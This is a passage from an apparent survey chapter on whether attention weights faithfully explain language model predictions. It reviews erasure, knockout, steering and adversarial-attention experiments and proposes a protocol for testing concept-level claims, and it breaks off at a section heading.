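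The formula for $\hat y$ shows why such weights can be easy to find. If the recurrent network has mixed the words so thoroughly that all their scores lie between −4.7 and −4.5, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the prediction in such a task is a single number, while an average film review in the data has 179 words, and so 179 weights to adjust.

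The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are strong evidence of diabetes, so the model needs to attend to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter raise two objections to the search. The first is that a trained network computes its attention weights from the text, whereas the search replaced them directly, separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the replacement weights, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

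They also object that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one. They describe attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". Finding another set of weights that gives the same prediction does not prove that the original weights are false or meaningless.

### Four tests of trained attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that an analyst can run before using attention to explain a particular model:

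- **Even weights.** Train the model with the same attention weight on every word. If it does as well as before, the task did not need attention.
- **Random seeds.** Train the model several times from different random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary between ordinary models.
- **A simpler model.** Give the trained attention weights to a small network that sees each word without its context, and see whether they help it.
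- **An adversarial model.** Train a whole second model to make the same predictions with attention weights as different as possible.

The table gives F1 scores for the first, third and fourth tests. The film-sentence task uses single sentences from reviews.

| Model | Diabetes | Type of anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
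| BiLSTM with even weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple model with even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model that learns its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model with the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model with adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

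Attention clearly helped on the diabetes task and made little difference for film sentences. On two news tasks not in the table, using uniform attention weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks from the remaining tests. If a model does not need attention, its attention weights are a poor test case for either side of the dispute.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed. Attention weights for sentences from film reviews were quite stable across the models, but those for patients without diabetes varied a lot. The large differences that Jain and Wallace had found for these patients were therefore less remarkable than they seemed. But users cannot assume that an explanation of one model holds for a retrained version, because two equally accurate models can attend to different words.

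The simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they explain the BiLSTM's predictions, because a word can be useful for a task without having driven a particular prediction. The weights may also carry some of the BiLSTM's information about context, which the simple model has no access to.

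The adversarial test answers the complaint that no trained model produces the alternative weights. Its training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversarial model and $b$ the original one. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards more different weights. The models in the table's third row matched the original's F1 scores closely while their attention weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51. (The last row uses weights from more extreme versions.)

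Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, though less easy than the text-by-text search had suggested. They also say that the results should caution anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation of a model in its attention weights. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. However, the adversarial model has different parameters from the original. Its existence shows that predictions alone do not determine attention, but not whether each model's attention is a true account of that model.

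### Exclusive and sufficient explanations

Under an exclusive explanation, the model predicted a negative review because of "waste" and nothing else. A sufficient explanation only identifies something that was enough for the prediction. If a review says "a waste of time", "terribly acted" and "I left early", each phrase might be enough, and an explanation that mentions just one is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace recognise this possibility, though they would want the model to highlight all three.

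Demanding exclusivity seems too strict, since people rarely expect it of explanations in other areas. But sufficiency alone is not enough, because a useful explanation also has to pick out something that makes a difference. In the example where all scores lie between −4.7 and −4.5, attention to "waste" alone is sufficient for the prediction, but so is attention to "was", "a" or any other word, because the network has spread the same information everywhere. Saying that the model attended to "waste" is then true but explains almost nothing about why it predicted a negative review.

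### Removing what the model attended to

Erasure tests check whether a model's prediction changes when attention weights are removed. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used models that sort texts into five or ten classes, such as question topics on Yahoo Answers or review ratings. Their main model attends to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They set the largest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen sentence.

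Removing the most attended sentence changed the model's decision for only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. For 84% to 90% of texts, neither removing that sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision. Attention was still informative, because removing the most attended sentence nearly always affected the model's class probabilities more than removing the random one did. In the exceptions, the two sentences tended to have similar attention weights.

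A text often has several sentences that each reveal its topic, so a decision should survive the loss of one even if attention explains the decision well. Serrano and Smith make this point, and their next test allows for it. They removed items one after another, starting with the most attended, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by gradients, which estimate how much the model's confidence would change if an item's attention weight changed slightly. In the two-class formula above, this gradient is proportional to $s_t$, the amount a word adds per unit of attention.

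For all 16 models that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking outperformed the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often gave a slightly better ranking than the gradient alone. This product corresponds to $\alpha_t s_t$, a word's full contribution to the average, so the result is consistent with the case for value-weighting. In models that attended to individual words, the decision often stayed the same until a large share of the words had been removed, including many with tiny weights.

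In models that did not mix information between words before applying attention, attention indicated importance about as well as gradients or better. This matches the result for Jain and Wallace's averaging model. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and not a fail-safe one, which seems the fairest summary of the experiments on recurrent networks.

### Why use attention at all?

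Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the purpose of the dispute. They observe that its participants mostly want to give a model developer a faithful account of which input words mattered most for a prediction. Input-attribution methods, also called saliency methods, are designed for this. These methods usually cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle.

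Saving computation is a weak reason to prefer attention to gradients or word deletion. A gradient needs one extra backward pass through the model and a line of code. Deleting each of $n$ words in turn needs $n+1$ runs, which is slower but still practical for short texts. Bastings and Filippova also cite a translation study by Ding and colleagues in which these methods matched words to their translations better than attention did.

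Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if attention could also explain the models without additional tools. They add that the dispute has prompted work on making attention more faithful. Neither point gives a developer who can already compute gradients a reason to prefer attention weights.

A better reason for using attention in concept-linked explanations is that each attention weight applies to a pair of words. Attention patterns are therefore relevant to the claim that a head links symptoms to drugs, and Bastings and Filippova agree that studying the role of attention inside a model is a legitimate aim. But an analyst should start with input attribution to test the claim that the model answered "aspirin" because the text mentioned the drug.

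Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that input attribution has problems too. Deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the prediction may change because the text is odd. Some methods also give unreliable results, and a list of important words is only a small part of an explanation.

### What carries over to transformers

Much of the literature does not test transformers. Apart from the two papers that started the dispute, Bibal and colleagues list 22 studies that test particular kinds of model, and only nine of these include a transformer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) adds that the original positions on both sides rest mainly on experiments, so there is little theory for extending the results to other model designs.

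The mixing problem carries over to transformers and becomes worse, because they mix tokens again in every layer. Non-uniqueness also carries over for single heads. Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same head output on long texts.

The finding that BiLSTMs hardly need attention does not carry over to transformers. A BiLSTM can rely mostly on its recurrent part, but a transformer can move information between tokens only through attention. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which the effect of changing attention weights depended heavily on the task. The effect was small when a recurrent model classified a single text. In translation and in tasks that compare two texts, changing the weights badly hurt performance, and attention appeared to agree with measures of importance. Even if a model needs attention as a whole,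 it may not need a particular head. When Kovaleva and colleagues gave single BERT heads uniform attention weights, accuracy sometimes rose.

Serrano and Smith's removal results do not generalize in the same way. They tested only the final attention layer of classifiers, and note that models with several heads might behave differently. A model that generates text also chooses among thousands of tokens, so its top choice may change for trivial reasons.

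Bibal and colleagues also distinguish explanations of single decisions from explanations of a model's general behaviour. Most of the dispute concerns single decisions. Clark and colleagues' finding that a BERT head usually links objects to verbs concerns general behaviour. The 2019 experiments do not undermine that finding, only the practice of using it to explain a single answer.

### Recent tests on generative models

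By 2025, researchers had largely stopped asking in general whether attention is explanation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the 2019 critiques with helping move the field from looking at attention patterns to intervening on heads. Newer studies compare attention with the measured effects of changing a model or its input, and their results depend on how the analyst uses the attention weights.

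The strongest result in favour of attention comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They wanted to predict how much the probability of a model's answer would fall if parts of the prompt were missing. Averages over all heads had proved accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. They therefore gave each head its own coefficient. The predicted influence of a part of the prompt, $p$, is

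$$w_p=\sum_h \theta_h\,a_h(p)$$

where $a_h(p)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $p$ while the model writes its answer. To set the coefficients $\theta_h$, they removed random parts of many training prompts and measured the effects. After that, the method needs no further removals, yet its predictions are about as reliable as those of methods that repeat the removals for every new prompt.

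In one example, Phi-3.5-mini lists a kicker's field goals from a report of an American football game. One head attends to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. The coefficients can give more weight to the first head than to the others.

This shows that attention weights contain reliable information about influence, but identifying which heads to trust required the removals as well as the weights. A large coefficient also doesn't prove that the head itself carries the influence, because its attention may only resemble that of other heads that do.

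Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, got useful predictions without learning any coefficients. They averaged the heads within each layer of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and looked for the single strongest route from each prompt token to the answer. A step between positions with attention weight $A$ has a resistance of $2/A$, and a token's score depends on the lowest total resistance over all layers. A weight of 0.4 gives a resistance of 5 and a weight of 0.02 gives 100, so a single step with a low attention weight gives the whole route a high resistance.

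To test the score, they replaced tokens with others of the same kind and measured the change in the model's preference for its answer. The rank correlation between score and effect was 0.52 to 0.68. This is high, given that the effects of two different random replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. Attention rollout and attention flow did much worse because they add up many weak routes, and early tokens have more of these. For the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens in exactly the order they appear in the prompt for 383 of 384 prompts.

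The tasks suited attention because the model always had to copy an answer from the prompt. To do this, some position must collect the answer from the token that contains it. In at least 94% of prompts, the best route from that token was a single jump. The results may not extend to questions that a model answers from what it learned in training.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, pushed every attention head in four models to attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers think help a model retain context. They report that attention to these tokens rose by 16% in one model and 24% in another. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B predicted text no better than before, the effect on OPT-1.3B was mixed, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get slightly worse in a preliminary test. Dangal and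 Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour without controlling it.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Pushing all heads in the same direction may help some and harm others, and the effects could cancel. The researchers also confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, while some of the effects they failed to find involved distances of 40 to 90 tokens. When Maka and colleagues instead forced selected heads to attend to selected words, translation accuracy did change.

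A head can also matter without attending mainly to the words an analyst has in mind. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) looks for heads through which a persuasive passage influences a model's choice between answers. It identifies them partly by transplanting head outputs from one run to another. At the ends of the answer options, the selected heads gave 22.2% of their attention to the passage. Of that, 38.9% went to punctuation and 11.2% to pieces of entity names, so names in the passage received about 2.5% of these heads' attention. A concept linker would ignore the punctuation and report the names, but the transplants cannot show which tokens mattered because they replaced each head's whole output.

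### Applying the dispute to concepts

None of these studies examines what happens when an analyst replaces tokens with concepts. Grouping tokens by concept could remove some of the instability, because attention can move between two names for the same thing without changing the concept label. But if attention has no effect on the model's output, grouping would not change that.

Suppose a text contains "aspirin", "acetylsalicylic acid" and "patient", and each counts as one token. The prediction depends on the weighted average of the tokens' scores, as in the formula for the BiLSTM. In case 1, the two drug names each have a score of 2 and "patient" has a score of 0. In case 2, the network has mixed the words completely, and every score is 1.4.

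| Weights on "aspirin", "acetylsalicylic acid", "patient" | Share of the concept aspirin | Average score, case 1 | Average score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.0, 0.0, 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Moving attention between the two drug names gives a JSD of 0.20 between the token weights but 0 between the concept shares. Both explanations are now "attention to aspirin", so a critic could no longer object that two different explanations fit the same prediction. In case 1, this explanation is also informative, because taking attention away from the concept changes the result.

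In case 2, the concept's share of attention can fall from 0.7 to 0 without changing the prediction. The label "aspirin" is just as stable when attention moves between synonyms, but it does not explain the result. Removing both drug names at the attention layer and rescaling would also leave the score at 1.4.

The original experiments contain examples of both kinds of change. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in some of Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the alternative weights shifted attention to another occurrence of the correct word. Grouping by concept would count the two occurrences together and remove the difference. In the film review, the weight moved from "waste" to "was", and no sensible grouping would put those words under the same concept.

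Nobody appears to have measured how often each kind occurs. The diabetes and anemia data would suit such a study, because hospital summaries contain many terms that UMLS covers. An analyst could compute the JSD between the original and alternative weights before and after grouping the tokens. Merging tokens can never raise the JSD, whatever the groups are, so the analyst would need to compare any drop with the drop from random groups of the same sizes. Only a larger drop than the random groups produce would show that attention tends to move between words with related meanings.

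Broader concepts make the label more stable but less detailed. If attention moves from "aspirin" to "ibuprofen", the label "analgesic" stays the same, and so does "drug". The label at the top of WordNet's noun hierarchy is "entity", which hardly any movement between nouns could change. An analyst could therefore make almost any attention pattern look reliable by choosing a general enough concept.

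Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, come closest to testing concept relations in this context. They hoped to use attention to study how models represent the relation between a category and a broader one, such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". When they shuffled the tokens' vectors, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, the resulting patterns still looked linguistically meaningful. Someone searching any of these patterns for WordNet relations could probably find convincing examples. The result suggests that judging patterns by eye can mislead, but they give no figures to show how often.

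They also report that a token's vector becomes much less similar to its original vector by the middle layers, and conclude that attention in later layers no longer connects individual words. That conclusion is too strong, since Brunner and colleagues could still identify most of the original words from BERT's last layer. But later vectors also contain information from other tokens, so a link from "Labradoodle" to "dog" in a later layer may have nothing to do with the breed.

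## Tests of whether the concept makes the difference

Suppose a model reads a note about a patient who takes aspirin and has bleeding gums, and one of its attention heads attends strongly from "bleeding" to "aspirin". This link explains the model's answer only if the attention affects the answer, and does so because the word "aspirin" refers to the drug rather than because of the word's position, spelling, or how often it appears near "bleeding" in the training data.

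Blocking or changing attention weights can show whether the attention matters but not why, because blocking a token removes its meaning, wording and position together. To isolate the concept, researchers need comparisons that change the concept and as little else as possible.

### A preference that did not come from the knowledge graph

In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) tried to improve a language model by adding a knowledge graph to its attention. Their controls also make the study useful for post-hoc explanation. They tested flan-t5-small, a model with 77 million parameters, on 200 questions that require facts from several passages. A program linked names and noun phrases in the passages to concepts, then connected concepts that occurred together or had similar vectors. The graph therefore recorded associations rather than curated relations such as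 "treats".

The researchers added a bias to the attention score of each pair of tokens that mention concepts:

$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+\mu_i\mu_j\left(\theta_1 w_{ab}+\theta_2 e^{-\gamma d_{ab}}\right)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the concepts that tokens $i$ and $j$ mention, $w_{ab}$ is the strength of the link between them, and $d_{ab}$ is the number of steps between them in the graph. The factors $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure confidence in linking each token to its concept, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The language model stayed frozen, and only $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ were trained.

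The datasets mark which facts support the right answer, so Duggal and colleagues could separate relevant concepts from distractors. With the bias on, pairs of relevant concepts received 2.758 times as much attention as other concept pairs, and the ratio exceeded 1 for all 197 questions that had both kinds of pair. The ratio was 2.759 with the bias off, so these results are not evidence that the graph steered attention towards the relevant concepts.

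Part of this preference came from simpler causes. Some pairs were two tokens from the same concept, such as "heart" and "failure", and excluding them lowered the ratio to 2.29. Relevant concepts also tended to be closer together in the text. The researchers then kept only distractor pairs within the range of distances that the relevant pairs covered, which lowered the ratio to 2.03.

The bias was too small to change any answers. Its average size was 0.002, while the attention scores had a standard deviation of 4.30. Adding 0.002 to one token's score raises an attention weight of 0.30 to about 0.3004. The largest change in any output logit was typically 0.006, and the smallest gap between the model's top two tokens was typically 0.93. Both $\theta$ values started at 0.01 and training moved them in very small steps, so the bias was weak partly by design.

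Duggal and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying it. F1 here measures how many words the model's answers share with the correct ones.

| Bias multiplied by | Average bias | Answers changed, of 200 | F1 | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 0 | – | 0.188 | 2.759 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.188 | 2.758 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 2 | 0.188 | 2.748 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 9 | 0.190 | 2.648 |
| 1,000 | 1.957 | 122 | 0.157 | 2.257 |
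| 10,000 | 19.57 | 136 | 0.111 | 2.445 |

A stronger bias made the answers worse and never raised the ratio. Distractors were also well connected in the graph, so they received much of the extra attention.

The measurement with the bias off is itself post-hoc, because it describes an ordinary trained model. Unmodified flan-t5-small gave pairs of relevant concepts about twice as much attention as distractors, even after distance matching, and the cause is unknown. The researchers matched only the range of distances, so the relevant pairs may still have been closer on average. Relevant concepts also often share a sentence, and a model may attend more within a sentence than between sentences. Nobody blocked this attention to test whether the answers depended on it, so its effect on them is also unknown.

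The model was small and often wrong, so larger models may behave differently. All three authors work for a company, SeKondBrain AI Labs, but commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result because the mechanism that failed was their own.

### Wrong concepts that work almost as well

Duggal and colleagues also tested a second mechanism, which let the text's tokens attend directly to vectors for concepts retrieved from the graph. A faulty normalisation step in an early version ruined the model's answers. After they fixed that step and trained the mechanism for three passes over 500 questions, F1 rose from 0.188 to 0.221, a statistically significant gain.

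They then trained and tested the same mechanism, but gave each question the concepts from another question. F1 still rose to 0.213, so about three-quarters of the gain came from having extra parameters to train. The remaining difference of 0.008 between matched and mismatched concepts was not significant.

With a better measure of which concepts were relevant, the real concepts reached an F1 of 0.221 and the mismatched ones 0.211. This borderline difference came from only eight questions and disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with flan-t5-base, a model about three times as large. Both kinds of concepts then gave an F1 of 0.281, against 0.276 without the mechanism, and 198 of the 200 answers were identical.

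The attention weights alone would have been misleading. In one version, the mechanism gave each relevant concept 3.5 times as much attention as each distractor, but the preference was the same when the concepts came from another question, so it did not depend on the question's content.

A revised version of the attention bias was meant to favour concepts relevant to the question. It raised F1 to 0.197, but shuffling the relevance scores among the tokens gave the same F1. The trained bias had just reduced attention to all concepts by almost the same amount.

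Both controls can be adapted to an unmodified model. An analyst can keep its attention weights, shuffle the concept labels, and recompute the match. If the shuffled labels match just as well, the original labels explain the attention weights no better than randomly assigned ones.

### Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Elhelo and Geva used MAPS to find heads and then switched them off entirely, which removes everything those heads do. Attention knockout removes only the links between chosen tokens, by masking them the way generative models mask later tokens.

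In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Mor Geva and colleagues used this method to study how models recall facts. For each of GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" ("Apple"). They blocked attention from the last position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, in every head of several neighbouring layers at once.

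Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The models therefore seem to collect information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

This is good evidence that attention to the subject matters, but it does not show which heads matter or what information they carry. The subject's vector has changed a lot by the time the last position attends to it. The researchers projected this vector onto the vocabulary and measured what share of its top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Cancelling ten early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. So attention may retrieve a fact that a feed-forward network supplied.

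That division of labour may not hold in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that attention contributes more than feed-forward networks to factual recall in Qwen-based models. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cautions that the effect of blocking depends on which part of the prompt and which layers researchers choose.

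#### Blocking links between identities and cultural items

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, came closer to testing a particular relation. They asked models, for instance, whether a Chinese presenter, a Caucasian American presenter or either should speak about feng shui. A second version of each prompt changes only "Chinese", replacing it with an identity unrelated to feng shui, which controls for position and sentence structure.

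They measured how strongly a model prefers "either" to choosing a person:

$$S=\log\frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person})+P(\text{second person})}$$

The difference in $S$ between the two versions measures the effect of including the related identity in the prompt. To find attention heads that might produce this difference, the researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish the two versions using attention weights. They kept two or three heads per model that the classifier selected repeatedly across different groups of cultural items.

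In eight models, blocking these heads' attention from the related identity to the cultural item reduced the effect by 9% to 23%. In the four instruction-tuned models, blocking attention from the unrelated identity slightly increased the effect. For each of these four models, the researchers repeated the test with 100 random selections of heads from the same layers. None of the 400 random selections changed the effect as much as the chosen heads did.

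These controls make it likely that the links affect the answer. But most of the effect remained after blocking, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Floro and Benedetto chose and tested the heads on the same 66 cultural items, although they also tested the heads in versions of the models not used for selection. And since "Chinese" probably occurs near "feng shui" more often than the replacement does, the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of a cultural concept from that of co-occurrence in the training data.

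#### Names against descriptions

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied what happens when an option's name conflicts with its description. Their model, Laya, chooses between options such as "billing" and "technical", each followed by a description. The researchers moved the names between descriptions, so that "billing" might come before the description of technical problems. A version of Laya they had trained further chose the option with the originally correct name in 59% of 951 questions, and the option with the correct description in 33%.

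Laya places a marker before each option and reads the option's score from that position. On a sample of 320 questions, blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced name-following from 67% to 16%. Accuracy on the unaltered questions stayed at 90%. Blocking attention to the question, the other options or the rest of the text had no effect.

The average attention weight on the names had a correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking across layers, but only 0.01 across heads. An analyst who picked the head with the largest weight on "billing" would therefore have learned almost nothing about which head mattered.

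A concept linker would label that weight "billing" whichever description followed the name. The model could still have used the name's ordinary meaning, because the test separates names from descriptions but doesn't separate a name's spelling from its meaning. The questions were also synthetic, and the study covers only one model design.

### Reweighting attention while the model runs

Instead of blocking a link, researchers can strengthen it. PASTA, a method that Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced, lets a user highlight part of a prompt. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention weights of all other tokens by a small number $\alpha$ and rescales the result:

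$$A'_{ij}=\begin{cases}A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is highlighted}\\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $C_i$ makes the new weights add up to 1. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.01, a highlighted phrase with a weight of 0.30 ends up with 0.30 divided by 0.307, or about 0.98.

To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered every head separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. They kept heads that ranked high on every task they used for selection. The tasks included following formatting instructions, identifying a person's occupation, and accepting a new fact that contradicts an old one. These are the average scores:

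| Method | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.3 | 45.0 |
| Prompt with three worked examples | 73.5 | 59.7 |
| PASTA, heads chosen without the tested task | 85.9 | 77.8 |
| PASTA, heads chosen with the tested task | 95.5 | 85.2 |

Attention weights can affect what a model writes. When the prompt contained an old and a new fact, LLaMA-7B favored the new one in 58.5% of cases, and highlighting it raised that share to 99.6%.

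The results depended heavily on which heads were steered. On a task requiring answers in JSON, a structured data format, steering all of LLaMA-7B's heads gave worse results than a plain prompt. Too much emphasis on one part of the text can also reduce the influence of the rest. One PASTA setting made GPT-J produce valid JSON 91.5% of the time, but the content was correct only 18.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a plain prompt.

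*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two later methods that adjust every attention head. SpotLight guarantees the highlighted text a minimum share of attention, and InstABoost adds a fixed amount to that text's attention scores. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) adapts PASTA by using program analysis to choose which tokens to emphasise. A concept linker could similarly be used to select every mention of a UMLS concept.

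Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, change the key vectors before the model computes its attention weights. This adds about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA. They also compared the same words' keys when the question made the words relevant and when it did not. In some heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, the keys shifted in a consistent direction. The query-key part of these heads therefore responds to more than the word itself, although relevance to a question is not a concept from a repository.

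In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), PASTA with the recommended $\alpha$ of 0.01 made a model worse on IFEval, an instruction-following test. The attention heads were chosen using only a few handmade examples, so the result may understate what PASTA can do.

None of these results explains a model's ordinary answers. PASTA, like Maka and colleagues' experiments with forced attention, shows how a head can affect the output, and Zhang and colleagues selected the heads because steering them helped.

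### How interventions can mislead

A link can matter even if blocking it changes nothing. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off. In Llama-2 7B, the researchers could remove about 600 of the 1,024 heads and keep more than 90% of the original accuracy on a reasoning task. Several heads wrote the same answer, so removing one would reveal little. Information can also reach its destination before the blocked layer, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once.

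The opposite error is also possible. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya with randomised names, which reduced name-following to 11%. When they blocked its attention to the descriptions, name-following rose to between 56% and 58%. The model could still use the names, but they normally had little influence on its choice. Someone who saw only the blocked model would greatly overestimate the names' role.

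Interventions may also put a model in a state it would never otherwise enter. Dutta and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros disrupted the model's computation, so they used the head's average output instead. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, one of the models Floro and Benedetto studied, tripling the contribution of the link between identity and item made the effect weaker than it was with no intervention.

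Blocking a token also increases the weights on the others, because softmax redistributes the blocked token's weight. In the earlier example, "headache" gives 0.67 of its attention to "Aspirin", 0.24 to "treats" and 0.09 to itself. Blocking "Aspirin" raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The model loses information about the drug and receives three times as much from the other two words, and either change could alter the answer. Blocking a different token with a similar weight helps to show which change was responsible.

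### A protocol for "the model linked aspirin to bleeding"

None of these studies combines all the controls needed to support a claim about a repository concept. The following protocol combines them to test the claim that a model linked aspirin to bleeding when it answered a question.

The analyst writes a few hundred short notes. Each mentions two drugs, aspirin and the allergy drug loratadine, and then reports bleeding. The bleeding comes last so that its tokens can attend to the drug tokens. The model is asked whether one of the drugs could have caused the bleeding, and the outcome is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Neither answer contains the word "aspirin", so a head that only copies the drug's name cannot produce an effect on this outcome.

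1. **Choose the heads on other data.** The analyst selects heads that link drugs to their recorded side effects, using notes without aspirin or bleeding, and then fixes the selection. If these heads also favour aspirin in the test notes, the match is not just the luck of searching many heads. If they do not, the original match may have been luck, or the heads may be specific to other side effects.

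2. **Shuffle the concept labels.** The analyst keeps the attention weights and randomly swaps the labels "aspirin" and "loratadine" within each note, 1,000 times. If the true labels give a higher attention share than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the heads distinguish the two drugs. If they don't, "the model linked a drug to bleeding" is the most the evidence supports.

3. **Match the distances.** For every note, the analyst writes a second version in which the two drugs change places, keeping the number of tokens between each position and "bleeding" the same. If the extra attention moves with aspirin, position does not explain it. If it stays at the same place in the text, the heads are following position.

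4. **Substitute synonyms and other drugs.** "Acetylsalicylic acid" replaces "aspirin", with the attention summed over all its tokens. If the link survives, it does not depend on the spelling of "aspirin". If it disappears, the analyst should check that the model knows the longer name before concluding that the heads respond to wording. Other notes use warfarin, which also causes bleeding, or paracetamol, which rarely does. A further set replaces the bleeding with a sprained ankle. If the heads still favour "aspirin" there, they respond to the drug whatever the symptom.

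5. **Block the link.** The analyst blocks the chosen heads' attention from "bleeding" to "aspirin" and measures the change in the outcome. For comparison, the analyst blocks the same heads' attention to "loratadine", and then the link to "aspirin" in random heads from the same layers. A drop only for the chosen heads and aspirin would show that this link affects the answer. Similar drops in all three cases would point to general damage. If nothing changes, the analyst should block the link in all heads across several layers, in case other heads compensate. If there is still no change, the model does not appear to need this direct link, although information may travel from "aspirin" to the answer by another route.

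Substituting synonyms tests where the heads attend, and blocking tests whether the attention matters. To show that the concept makes the difference to the output, the analyst has to combine them by blocking the link in the substituted notes as well. Suppose the results look like this, with invented numbers:

| Drug in the note | "Yes" minus "No", before blocking | After blocking | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
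| aspirin | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| acetylsalicylic acid | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| warfarin | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| paracetamol | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 |

Replacing "aspirin" with "acetylsalicylic acid" preserves the effect, while replacing it with "paracetamol" almost eliminates it, so neither spelling nor the mere presence of a drug explains it. But warfarin has the same effect as aspirin, so "the model linked a drug that can cause bleeding to the bleeding" would be a better description than one that names aspirin. If acetylsalicylic acid had shown a drop of only 0.1 even though the model knew the name, the explanation would have to refer to the word "aspirin" rather than the drug.

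Co-occurrence could still explain every number in the table, because aspirin, its synonym and warfarin probably all appear near "bleeding" more often than paracetamol does. One test is to replace the bleeding with a heart attack. Aspirin often appears near "heart attack" because doctors prescribe it to prevent one. If the same heads push the model towards saying that aspirin could have caused the heart attack, they probably respond to association rather than causation.

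An invented drug provides a stricter test. Dutta and colleagues used fictional categories such as "tumpuses" so that their model could not rely on associations from training. A note could introduce "velorin" and explain that it stops blood from clotting. If blocking the link from "bleeding" to "velorin" also lowers the outcome, the reason cannot be that the two words appeared together in training. If blocking the link has no effect, the heads may depend on associations learned in training, or the model may handle facts stated in a note differently from facts it already knows.

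## Convincing explanations that are unfaithful

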